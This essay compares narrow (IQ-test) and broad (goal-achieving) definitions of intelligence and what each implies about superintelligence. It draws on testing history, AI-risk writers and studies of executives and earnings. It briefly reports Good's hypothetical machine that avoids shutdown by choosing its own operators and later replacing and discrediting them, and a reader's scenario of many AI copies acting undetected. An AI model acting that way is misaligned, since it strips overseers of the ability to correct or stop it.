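# Superintelligence and the definition of intelligence as effective decision-making

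## Where the two meanings of intelligence come from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms humans across virtually all cognitive domains. Since the mid-twentieth century, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether people could build such a system and how much power it would have. Both arguments depend on the meaning of "intelligence", which differs between writers.

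Two hypothetical people show how the two meanings of intelligence differ. The first solves almost any puzzle she is given and scored near the top on every test she took at school, but she manages her team of ten badly. She promises deadlines nobody can meet and misses the signs that her best engineer is about to leave. The second has average test scores and negotiates contracts for a living. He works out what the other side can't give up, waits while they talk, and usually gets the price he wanted. A psychologist comparing their test results would call her more intelligent, while someone judging how well each of them achieves their goals would choose him, at least in work that involves other people.

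In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at abstract problems like those in IQ tests, mathematics and coding benchmarks (standard sets of programming tasks for comparing AI systems). In the broad sense, it includes all the traits of a mind that make its decisions effective at reaching its goals, such as a negotiator's patience and ability to read other people. The narrow definition comes mainly from psychological testing and the broad one from AI research, though the people who built the first intelligence tests had a fairly broad definition in mind.

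### Tests and the g factor

The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), describes it as 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Binet compared each child's score with those of other children the same age. Lewis Terman of Stanford University then produced an English version, which became the Stanford-Binet test.

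The intelligence quotient, or IQ, began as a ratio. Testers divided a child's mental age, meaning the age at which a typical child performs equally well, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since given up mental age. They now fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15, so only two or three people in a hundred score above 130. An IQ therefore ranks a person against other people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence, which makes it awkward to apply to a machine.

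Some of the tests require very little knowledge. In John Raven's progressive matrices, the test-taker sees a short sequence of simple shapes, such as a circle in a box and then a circle with a cross in it, and picks the image that best continues the pattern. People who do well on this test also tend to do well on very different ones, such as tests of vocabulary, and the same holds for tests of reasoning, spatial thinking and most other mental abilities. The English psychologist Charles Spearman called what the scores have in common the g factor, with g for "general intelligence".

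To estimate g, a psychologist gives many people a varied set of tests and calculates how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. The psychologist then calculates one number per person that accounts for as much of the shared pattern as possible. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their g multiplied by a weight for that test, plus a remainder specific to the test. Tests with a high weight, such as Raven's, are called "g-loaded". On a typical test, g accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people. Because g is a summary of correlations, computing it does not identify a part of the brain or a process that produces it.

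In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a summary like that deserves its own word. He compares intelligence with physical strength, which is also a bundle of abilities that usually go together. By his figures, scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in the two hands correlates at 0.76. (A correlation of 1 would mean that either score determines the other exactly.) He also reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is surprisingly low for the best player in the world but still surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess. Alexander accepts both lessons, and concludes that the word is good enough to compare Einstein with a toddler but may not tell us whether Einstein was more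 intelligent than Beethoven.

### What the testers meant by the word

For Binet, the fundamental faculty of intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative", and the ability to adapt to circumstances. He did not define intelligence as skill at his tasks. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes his wording among some 70 others. David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard, described intelligence as the ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with the environment. Both descriptions would fit the negotiator well.

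Other psychologists defined intelligence much more narrowly. For Terman, it was the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Cyril Burt called it a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and said that in measuring it testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. Edwin Boring went furthest in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter take this definition seriously, arguing that if intelligence is a general ability that shows up only indirectly, through many kinds of performance, then skill at the abstract problems in the tests may be the most concrete description anyone can give of it. Some of the narrowing probably happened because a problem about shapes is far easier to put on paper than a problem about when to stop talking.

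Even defenders of IQ testing have rejected Boring's version. During the controversy over Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve*, the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted a statement of what she regarded as accepted findings. The *Wall Street Journal* printed it in December 1994, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. The statement, *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, learning from experience and figuring out what to do, and as "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts".

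She invited 131 researchers to sign. A hundred replied by the deadline, of whom 52 signed and 48 declined. Only seven of those 48 said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, and 11 said they didn't know enough to judge. The count is decent evidence that experts on testing shared this idea of intelligence, though it tells us less about the rest of the statement. (Herrnstein and Murray had suggested that genes may partly explain average IQ differences between racial groups, and the statement defended the suggestion; mainstream science now considers it discredited.)

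The signatories still stopped well short of the broad definition. They wrote that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, "nor are they intended to". They held that such traits matter, sometimes a great deal, for success in many jobs, but are not part of intelligence. On their account, the puzzle-solver's trouble with her team may come from her personality, and she can still be as intelligent as her scores suggest.

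### Agents, goals and environments

AI researchers, by contrast, wanted to compare people, dogs, robots and chess programs, and tests designed for schoolchildren couldn't do that. Some of the tasks in those tests, such as remembering digits and doing sums, are trivial for a computer. A ranking against humans also means little for machines that may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude.

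Legg and Hutter looked for what existing definitions of intelligence had in common. They found that nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, and that most connect intelligence with achieving some aim in situations the individual could not fully foresee. They condensed this into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats this definition as a landmark.

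An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an organisation or a machine. The environment is everything outside the agent that it deals with. The agent acts on the environment and receives signals back, which Legg and Hutter call perceptions. For the negotiator, the environment includes the people across the table, the market and the deadline. His actions are mostly what he says or holds back, and his perceptions are the other people's answers and facial expressions. The goal is what the agent is trying to bring about, here a contract at a good price. Legg and Hutter grant that something without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequence.

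Without the phrase "wide range" in the definition, a chess program would count as brilliant because it wins at chess, and bacteria would count as brilliant because they reproduce so well. The bacteria example comes from Legg and Hutter, who use it jokingly to warn about how to test animals.

Legg and Hutter say their definition doesn't conflict with the statement that Gottfredson's colleagues signed, because an agent needs reasoning, planning and learning to succeed in many environments. But the signatories listed abilities, while Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, including some that humans may lack. If charm helps an agent reach its goals across many environments, it contributes to the agent's intelligence, whether or not charm counts as "intellectual".

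Measuring intelligence by its effects is difficult because what an agent achieves depends partly on its resources, meaning everything it can draw on besides the quality of its decisions, such as money, computers, office, allies and legal authority. If the negotiator's employer had been the only possible buyer, a much worse negotiator might have got the same price. Legg and Hutter's one-line definition does not mention resources, but other AI researchers had noticed the problem. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in reaching goals. John McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes money and physical strength. Pei Wang, whom *On the universal definition of intelligence* discusses alongside Legg and Hutter, defines it as the capacity to adapt while operating with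 insufficient knowledge and resources. The broad definition is closest to McCarthy's. It includes any trait of a mind that makes its decisions effective, but excludes money because money is not a trait of a mind.

### Charisma and the kidneys

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued informally for the broad meaning in a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*. He complained that people hear "intelligence" and think of "booksmarts", such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They then conclude that a very intelligent machine would be like a super-professor and not much to worry about. He thought they should instead picture a human being compared with every other animal. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, but their descendants walked on the moon.

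He argues that people who say "It takes more than intelligence to succeed professionally" overlook that charisma comes from the brain too, and talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that people had to invent guns. When people ask where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans had no money either, and people invented it.

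The reply about charisma is good, and it is a small example of the broad definition. Brains do the work of persuading people, so an account of what brains can do should include persuasion. The replies about guns and money seem weaker to me when applied to any single agent.

Yudkowsky shows that intelligence gave our species its resources, including guns and money. But many minds produced these over thousands of years, and someone who needs a gun this afternoon either already has one or doesn't. The history of our species doesn't show how fast one new agent could turn good decisions into resources of its own.

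### From "ultraintelligent" to "superintelligence"

The idea of machines that outdo people is older than either definition. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline with Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

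The statistician I. J. Good supplied the first definition that later writers kept returning to. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mostly about how the brain works and how a machine might imitate it, but a short, famous passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

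Good did not spell out what counts as an intellectual activity, and the explosion argument hardly needs him to. It requires a machine that is very good at designing machines, a technical skill fairly close to the narrow definition. In a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes, Good had wider abilities in mind, including political skill that a machine good only at solving puzzles would lack. He considers the suggestion that people could switch the machine off, and answers that it could recommend the appointment of its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed.

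The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and wrote of "superhuman intelligence". A few years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the breadth explicit. He wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a superintelligence has to outdo even the ablest people by a wide margin in nearly every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". In a 2009 contribution to Edge, an online magazine, he said that intelligence itself also covers creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts.

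Most later writers quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Wikipedia gives it, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz falls short because it beats people in only one domain. The definition no longer names social skill, but "virtually all domains" plainly includes it. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom himself concedes that a similar preliminary definition is vague, and objected that Bostrom calls AI dangerous without diagnosing its methods in detail.

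### Why the choice of meaning matters

On the narrow definition, the claim that a superintelligence would be powerful means that a machine far better than people at abstract problems would also be able to bring about large effects in the world, even against resistance. That could easily be false. Anyone who believes it should give some evidence that skill at abstract problems carries over to persuading people, waiting for the right moment and choosing what to work on.

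On the broad definition, the claim is much harder to deny. A machine whose decisions are far better at reaching its goals will, other things being equal, reach more of them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws this conclusion from Legg and Hutter's definition, which it says "measures what matters for control". It argues that when two agents with very different levels of intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. This follows only partly from the definition. It is also a claim about the world, since an agent that succeeds across many environments may still fail in a particular one, such as where its opponent owns the building and has legal authority.

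The broad definition also makes it harder to establish that a given machine is superintelligent. High scores in mathematics and coding would be strong evidence under the narrow definition, but the broad one also covers what the negotiator does, and a machine with those scores may not be able to do that. An argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" if it uses the scores to show that a machine is superintelligent and then relies on the broad definition to draw conclusions about the machine's power.

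## What the broad definition includes and what it leaves out

The broad definition counts as intelligence any trait of a mind that makes its decisions effective at reaching its goals. Effectiveness is judged by the agent's own goals, good or bad, so a successful fraudster may be highly intelligent.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron proposed a very similar definition in 1985. As he restates it in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018), intelligence consists of potentially general traits that would help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those goals might be. A general trait isn't tied to one kind of task or subject, so knowing the price of timber doesn't count as intelligence, even though it's useful to a builder. Baron includes dispositions as well as capacities, so perseverance and open-mindedness count alongside mental speed.

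Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go slightly further in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count as intelligence everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including the ability to aim a rifle, which is hardly a decision in the ordinary sense.

### The fixed-resources test

We can test whether a trait belongs in the definition by changing only how an agent makes decisions, while keeping its goals, resources, information and starting position the same. If the agent then gets better results, on average and across a range of situations, the trait that changed is part of its intelligence.

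MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) considers two agents that are equally good at getting what they want, but one needs far more resources to do it. The agent that uses fewer resources seems more intelligent. MIRI therefore suggested defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used", where optimization power is the ability to change the world to suit one's preferences.

Yudkowsky had proposed this division in 2008, and the economist Robin Hanson objected that it made little sense. Hanson preferred a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by "total resources" was handwaving. Money, computing time and a lifetime of memories don't add up to a single total. Even with one resource, two minds may not be equally well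 designed if one uses twice the computing to get twice the result, because the second half of the result may be much harder to get.

He fell back on ranking agents by "superior performance with the same resources", and admitted that the ranking might be partial, meaning that some pairs of agents can't be ranked. If one manager does better with a small budget and another with a large one, neither is simply the more intelligent. This is a weakness if someone wants a single number, but a comparison is enough to decide which traits count as part of intelligence.

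The broad definition easily includes calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about 80 per cent of the time when they feel 80 per cent sure. Most people aren't well calibrated, at least on hard questions. Baron reports that people's average confidence on difficult factual questions is considerably higher than the share they answer correctly. The definition also includes planning, reading other people, persuasion and creativity, because each can improve results without extra money or staff. Knowing when to stop thinking counts too. According to Baron, looking for more evidence or more options is rational only as long as the likely benefit outweighs the downsides.

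The definition leaves out wealth, muscle and inherited office because the test holds them fixed, and luck because it averages out. It also leaves out goals, for a reason Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If Alice ends up with a pineapple pizza, she has made a mistake, but Bob would have done well to get the same pizza. Nobody can judge their competence without knowing what they wanted.

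This applies only to final goals. If Alice decides to open a restaurant because she wants to be rich, that decision can be wrong. Baron uses a slightly different standard in his 1985 book *Rationality and Intelligence*, where effectiveness means success at "rationally chosen goals" and good thinkers consider goals other than the first one that comes to mind. By his standard, someone who spends ten years chasing a promotion without asking whether they want it has thought badly, but on the broad definition, they have thought badly only if the chase kept them from something they wanted more.

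### Two managers and an order of heaters

Suppose a company owns a hardware shop with six staff and a fixed budget. Martin runs it for a year, and in an imaginary rerun of that year, Rosa runs it instead. Both want to make as much profit as possible, and both have the same staff, suppliers, customers and sales records.

The manager has to order electric heaters in September. Each costs £40 and sells for £70, and any left over in spring go for £10, so the shop makes £30 on each heater it sells in winter and loses £30 on each one left over. According to the records, one winter in three is cold. The shop sells 300 heaters in a cold winter and 100 in a mild one.

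Martin has a strong feeling that this winter will be cold, and orders 300. If he is right, he makes £9,000. If the winter is mild, he makes £3,000 on the first hundred and loses £6,000 on the rest. Over many winters, he averages a profit of £1,000. Rosa trusts the records, orders 100, and makes £3,000 every time. The two managers have the same information and differ only in how much confidence they put in a feeling.

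Rosa then considers looking for a better weather forecast. Even a perfect one would only raise her average to £5,000 (£9,000 in one winter out of three and £3,000 in the other two), so she shouldn't spend more than £2,000 worth of money and time on it. She rings the supplier instead. She has noticed that he is worried about losing the shop's business, and she persuades him to take back unsold heaters at full price. Now she can order 300 without risk and average £5,000 without a forecast. Since a forecast is now worthless to her, she stops thinking about heaters and goes back to work.

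The phone call took some skill at reading people, thinking of an option that wasn't on the order form, and persuading. It was worth as much as perfect knowledge of the weather. If Rosa's uncle had owned the heater factory, she might have got the same deal without any of those skills, and her £5,000 would be much weaker evidence of her ability.

The example also shows why results alone are poor evidence. In a cold winter, Martin's order earns three times as much as Rosa's original order of 100, and a head office that looked only at that year would promote him. It couldn't rerun the year to see whether he was lucky. A reader commenting on *The Futility of Intelligence*, an online essay, similarly points out that one in sixteen equally competent generals would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance. Another reader suggests looking at how a general won, for example by asking whether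 other generals thought his tactics were brilliant or stupid. Head office could likewise ask Martin why he ordered 300 heaters.

### Where the mind ends and its equipment begins

The test depends on a boundary between the agent's mind, which changes, and its equipment, which stays fixed. The boundary is obvious for wealth and calibration, but several other traits are harder to place.

**Speed.** If Rosa could think ten times faster, she could compare many more suppliers before the September deadline, so the broad definition includes speed of thought. A person can't buy a faster brain, but a computer program can be made faster by buying a better chip. A sensible rule is to treat the computer that a program normally runs on as its brain, and any further computers as resources. Another is to give two programs identical computers and compare only the programs. Either rule is fair as long as the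 person making the comparison says which one they are using.

A definition of intelligence that ignores time and computing altogether gives silly results. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection has produced astonishing designs, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. He thinks human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

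**Memory and notebooks.** A good memory counts under the broad definition for the same reason speed does. A notebook doesn't count, because it is equipment and both managers in the test have the same equipment. But the habit of writing things down and checking the notes before deciding does count, because it belongs to the manager. In the introduction to *Rationality and Intelligence*, Baron says that thinking can be effective even when pencil and paper must replace a powerful memory, or when the thinker must rely on other people's expertise. He gives good administrators as an example of people we expect to think well in their work.

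The same goes for software. If Rosa spends her first week writing a program to track the stock, the program is a result of her decisions, and she gets credit for it. If Martin brought a program like this from an earlier job, it is part of his starting position, and a fair comparison would give Rosa a copy.

Information is harder to account for than notebooks. The test fixes what the agent knows at the start but lets it find out more, since choosing what to find out is a decision. But people gain both skills and facts from experience, and it is often hard to tell the two apart. A manager who senses that a supplier is bluffing may be remembering a thousand earlier conversations or may have learned a general skill from them. Training likewise gives an AI system both skills and facts, so it is hard to give two systems the same information and compare only how they use it.

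**Self-control.** Linda Gottfredson's statement on intelligence excludes character and personality from the word's meaning. The fixed-resources test includes at least part of them. If Martin knows that he shouldn't send an angry email to his best customer and sends it anyway, a more patient Martin would get better results from the same shop. The definition is about effective decisions, and a decision that he abandons a minute later wasn't very effective, even though one could reply that the decision was good and only the execution failed.

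Baron adds that intelligence tests don't exclude dispositions either. Psychologists could try to measure pure capacities such as mental speed, but outside experiments they don't, so a persistent test-taker gets some credit for persistence. He also describes a study by Perkins and colleagues in which students were able to think of opposing arguments but weren't disposed to look for them. The students wrote down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money for public schools would significantly improve teaching, and most wrote more arguments for their own side than for the other. When the researchers asked them to try harder on both sides, they added very few arguments for their own side and many for the other.

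Suppose Rosa gets the deal on heaters because she has paid every bill on time for ten years. If the comparison starts this September, her reputation is a resource, and Martin should have it too. If it starts ten years earlier, her reputation is a result of good decisions and counts in her favour. Unless we specify the starting date, we can count the same reputation twice, as an advantage the agent has and as proof of its intelligence.

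A person with spare money can hire staff but can't copy herself, whereas someone with a suitable computer can run many copies of an AI system. The computers are resources, so a thousand copies with a thousand computers don't pass the test merely because they get more done than one copy. The test is how well the copies use the computers, which depends on whether they divide the work sensibly, share what they learn and avoid all making the same mistake.

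The choice of which agent to compare also matters. A group of copies of an AI can be an agent, just as a company can, and its decisions may be better or worse than those of any single copy. A reader replying to a repost of Dwarkesh Patel's *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) imagines thousands of nearly identical copies working towards shared goals, and expects people to have trouble preventing or even detecting what they do. To assess this claim about the group, we'd need to know how many computers the group has and how well it coordinates, as well as how intelligent each copy is.

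Some critics conclude from cases like these that a superintelligent machine would think the same way people do, only with better tools. They say that people describe such a machine as having faster processing, a larger memory and instant sharing of knowledge between copies. On this view, these advantages would let the machine produce more without thinking better, much as a printing press produces far more pages than a scribe without being a better writer.

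The critics are right about some cases. If a company gets better answers from its AI system by renting ten times as many computers, it has mostly bought resources. But the broad definition requires only better decisions from the same start, and an agent can make those by applying ordinary methods faster and more consistently. A manager who could read every supplier's contract before lunch would get better terms, even if she used no method that Martin doesn't know.

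Equipment can also be the product of decisions, as Yudkowsky's remark that people had to invent guns suggests. If an AI system started with Rosa's budget and laptop and earned enough in a year to rent a data centre, the data centre would be evidence that the system made good decisions. This applies only to equipment that the agent itself acquired. People designed, paid for and built the first computers that any AI system ran on, so those computers are evidence of how good those people's decisions were.

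### The capacity reading and the outcome reading

"The ability to achieve goals" can mean how good an agent's decisions are when its goals, resources and starting position stay fixed (the capacity reading), or how fully the agent achieves its goals, whatever it started with (the outcome reading).

The two readings give the same result for Rosa and Martin over many winters, because both managers start with the same shop. They give different results for a mediocre heir who inherits 400 shops. On the outcome reading, he may be more intelligent than Rosa, since he gets more of what he wants. On the capacity reading, we would first have to ask what Rosa would have done with 400 shops.

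Patel, a podcaster, describes how he slid from one reading to the other in conversation. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel decided that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would come out on top. That follows on the outcome reading. But as Patel himself points out, Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and the capacity reading keeps the office fixed. One of his readers asked a question that fits the capacity reading much better: would Trump be more effective at achieving his goals with 10 more IQ points? (IQ is only part of what the broad definition covers, but the question changes the mind and leaves the office alone.)

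On the capacity reading, intelligence depends on how well an agent controls things, while power also depends on how much it controls. The heir can move more money with one careless email than Rosa can with a year of good decisions. Legg and Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* is closer to this reading because it treats intelligence as a property of the agent and distinguishes the agent from its environment and goal.

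On the capacity reading, a superintelligence could make far better decisions than any person and still achieve very little, because it has no money, no allies and nobody willing to act on its advice. Whether it could get such support is an empirical question. On the outcome reading, a superintelligence that achieves little is impossible by definition, so the definition removes that question without answering it.

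### What the broad definition gains and what it costs

The main advantage of the broad definition is that it applies to minds that work very differently from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, they say, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, whatever it is made of. MIRI argues that performance is usually what we care about anyway, such as when we want to know whether an AI system could replace human workers or improve itself without their help.

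The main drawback of the broad definition is that it is much harder to test. A psychologist can give a thousand people the same puzzles in an afternoon, but can't have them all run the same shop. Yudkowsky accepts that his own version can't be measured exactly on any real-world problem, and MIRI calls its definition imprecise. MIRI argues that engineers made progress on self-driving cars without first settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one. That is a fair reason to start work without an exact definition, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a particular system has passed a given threshold.

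Good tests are scarce, so people tend to use the ones they have. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* observes that many definitions of intelligence include adaptive decision-making, but the items on widely accepted IQ tests look nothing like it. People, including scientists, often talk as if the tests measured adaptive decision-making.

Putting so many traits under one word can also hide the differences between them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where they are strong. Traits like Rosa's calibration and persuasiveness might roughly go together in people, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they do in a machine. "More intelligent overall" may therefore be a poor guide to what a system will do in a negotiation.

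The broad definition can also lead to circular explanations, in which an agent succeeded because it was intelligent and we know it was intelligent because it succeeded. The capacity reading can avoid this. A reader replying to *The Futility of Intelligence* argues that "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" is informative because it rules out luck, overwhelming numbers or better technology as the explanation. But it is informative only if somebody has checked the numbers and the technology, and has some evidence of Lee's judgement besides the victories.

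## How far test scores and good decisions come apart in people

If the people with the highest IQ scores also made the best decisions, the narrow and broad definitions would identify the same people as the most intelligent, and the choice between them would matter much less. Psychologists have checked this directly by giving people both IQ tests and tests of decision-making. Economists and sociologists have compared test scores with later achievements in very large samples, but this evidence is less direct because income and office also depend on luck, family and what a person wanted from life.

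### Testing decisions directly

In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave adults from varied backgrounds seven sets of decision problems. One set measures calibration. Another asks people to apply a rule to choose between options with several features, such as consumer products or pension plans. A third is about sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered. If Martin pays a deposit for a trade fair and then learns that none of his suppliers will be there, the deposit shouldn't affect whether he goes, because he can't get it back.

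People who did well on one of the seven sets tended to do well on the others, so the researchers combined them into one score for decision-making competence. People with higher scores also tended to do better on tests of cognitive ability. They reported fewer of the mishaps that usually follow from bad decisions, such as missing a flight, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability, which suggests that the new test isn't just another IQ test. With an earlier version for teenagers, Parker and Fischhoff allowed for two measures of cognitive ability and still found that those with higher scores took fewer harmful risks.

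Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) later suggested in a review, *Decision-making competence*, that the score may also reflect motivation, experience and emotional control. Under the fixed-resources test, at least motivation and emotional control would count as part of intelligence. However, the decision-making tests use hypothetical problems on paper, so nobody has to persuade a supplier or notice that an engineer is about to resign. The tests cover more of the broad definition than Raven's matrices do, but leave out most of what the negotiator is good at.

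The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that rationality differs from what IQ tests measure. Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for failing to think rationally despite having enough intelligence to do so. In experiments with American university students, he and West found that those with high SAT scores were about as likely as the others to favour arguments for their own side. The wording of a choice also affected both groups' answers about equally when each student saw only one wording. When students saw both wordings, the high scorers did somewhat better, which suggests that they could avoid the mistake but didn't notice the need to.

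This supports the idea that ability is distinct from the disposition to use it, but it probably exaggerates how weakly the two are related. Universities had already selected these students partly on test scores, which makes any link with those scores harder to see. Scores on the broad test of rationality that the three psychologists later developed also correlate strongly with ordinary ability tests. Good reasoning as a whole is closely related to IQ, though particular biases may have little to do with it.

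### How a small correlation can have large effects

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Correcting for restriction of range, explained below, raises it to 0.27. The correlation was stronger when other people rated a leader's intelligence than when the leader took a written test. Observers may notice useful abilities that the tests miss, or they may assume that leaders are intelligent. Test scores correlated at only 0.17 with how effective people thought a leader was.

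A correlation of 0.27 means that one measure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other (0.27 squared). That share is small across a whole population, but the correlation can have a much larger effect on who reaches the very top.

If IQ and success both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.27, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 3.2 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent in success, compared with about 0.8 per cent for someone with an IQ of 100 and about 0.15 per cent for someone with an IQ of 70. Still, about 97 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 don't reach the top 1 per cent, and the average IQ of everyone in the top 1 per cent is only about 111. This is because few people have an IQ as high as 130, and the other factors that affect success together matter more than IQ.

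Restriction of range works in the other direction, making a real link look weaker. A correlation depends on how much people differ, so it shrinks when a study includes only people with similar scores. Let r be the correlation in the whole population, and let u be the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the population. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, the correlation in the selected group is

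r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is 0.5 in the population and the group has half the usual spread of ability, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.28 in the group. Ability matters as much as before, but the group is missing most of the people who would make its effect visible. The correction by Judge and colleagues, from 0.21 to 0.27, is what we'd expect if intelligence in their samples had about three-quarters of its normal spread.

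### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden used to examine nearly every 18-year-old man for military service. The examination included a four-part cognitive test and an interview in which a psychologist rated traits such as initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), linked these records to the later careers of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

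The median chief executive of a company with more than about $1.3 billion in assets had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He had done better than 92 per cent of men in the interview and was taller than 74 per cent. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability. As a group, the executives scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers on similar pay.

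Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait contributed to becoming a chief executive, giving the interview rating 58 per cent of the weight, the cognitive test 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. By these figures, an extra centimetre of height helped a man about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. The interview rating is closer than the cognitive test to the traits the broad definition adds, so its larger weight is some evidence that those traits matter. But the weight on height suggests that boards don't choose only on the quality of a man's decisions.

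When the researchers combined the three traits, the median large-company chief executive ranked above 95 per cent of men. More than 60,000 men still had a better combination, and about 18,000 of them had gone into management. For each large-company chief executive, more than a hundred of these men were in lower management jobs. Some surely didn't want the top job, but the researchers doubt that this is the main reason they hadn't reached it, and point to experience, connections and luck.

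The ratios in the study imply that only about one man in 9,000 ran a large company. With selection that strict, a correlation of about 0.25 between test scores and whatever gets a man the job would put the average executive roughly one standard deviation above the mean, which is about where these executives scored. Their above-average scores are therefore compatible with cognitive ability playing a modest role in who gets the job.

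Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as other men, and still earned 9.7 times as much after the researchers adjusted for the three traits. Among the executives themselves, the traits accounted for about 9 per cent of the differences in pay. This link is presumably weak partly because companies had already filtered out most low scorers, which restricted the range of scores. The researchers found no sign that very high intelligence was a handicap in the job, as pay rose with cognitive scores in a nearly straight line, except at the very lowest scores.

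In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used the same military records to study Swedish local politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians had higher cognitive scores and better leadership ratings than the people they represented. They also did better than their own siblings, so a privileged family can't be the whole explanation. At least in Sweden, politics doesn't seem to reward a kind of cunning unrelated to test scores. But the study didn't measure how much politicians achieve once they are in office.

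### Do scores stop mattering among top earners?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) covers 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Ability and wages were strongly related overall. Above about €60,000 a year, though, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) said the study found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages were more deserving than people who earned half as much, at least as far as cognitive ability goes. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quoted one of the researchers, who thought that luck and social background probably play a major role.

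In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, where the military also tests conscripts and the data are very similar, but he did not find one. The relation between ability and earnings looks almost the same in both countries for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but in Finland average ability keeps rising to the very top, and rises faster there. Scores also vary less among the highest earners. The middle half of scores spans about 1.5 standard deviations in the lower half of the earnings scale, and only 0.9 at the top.

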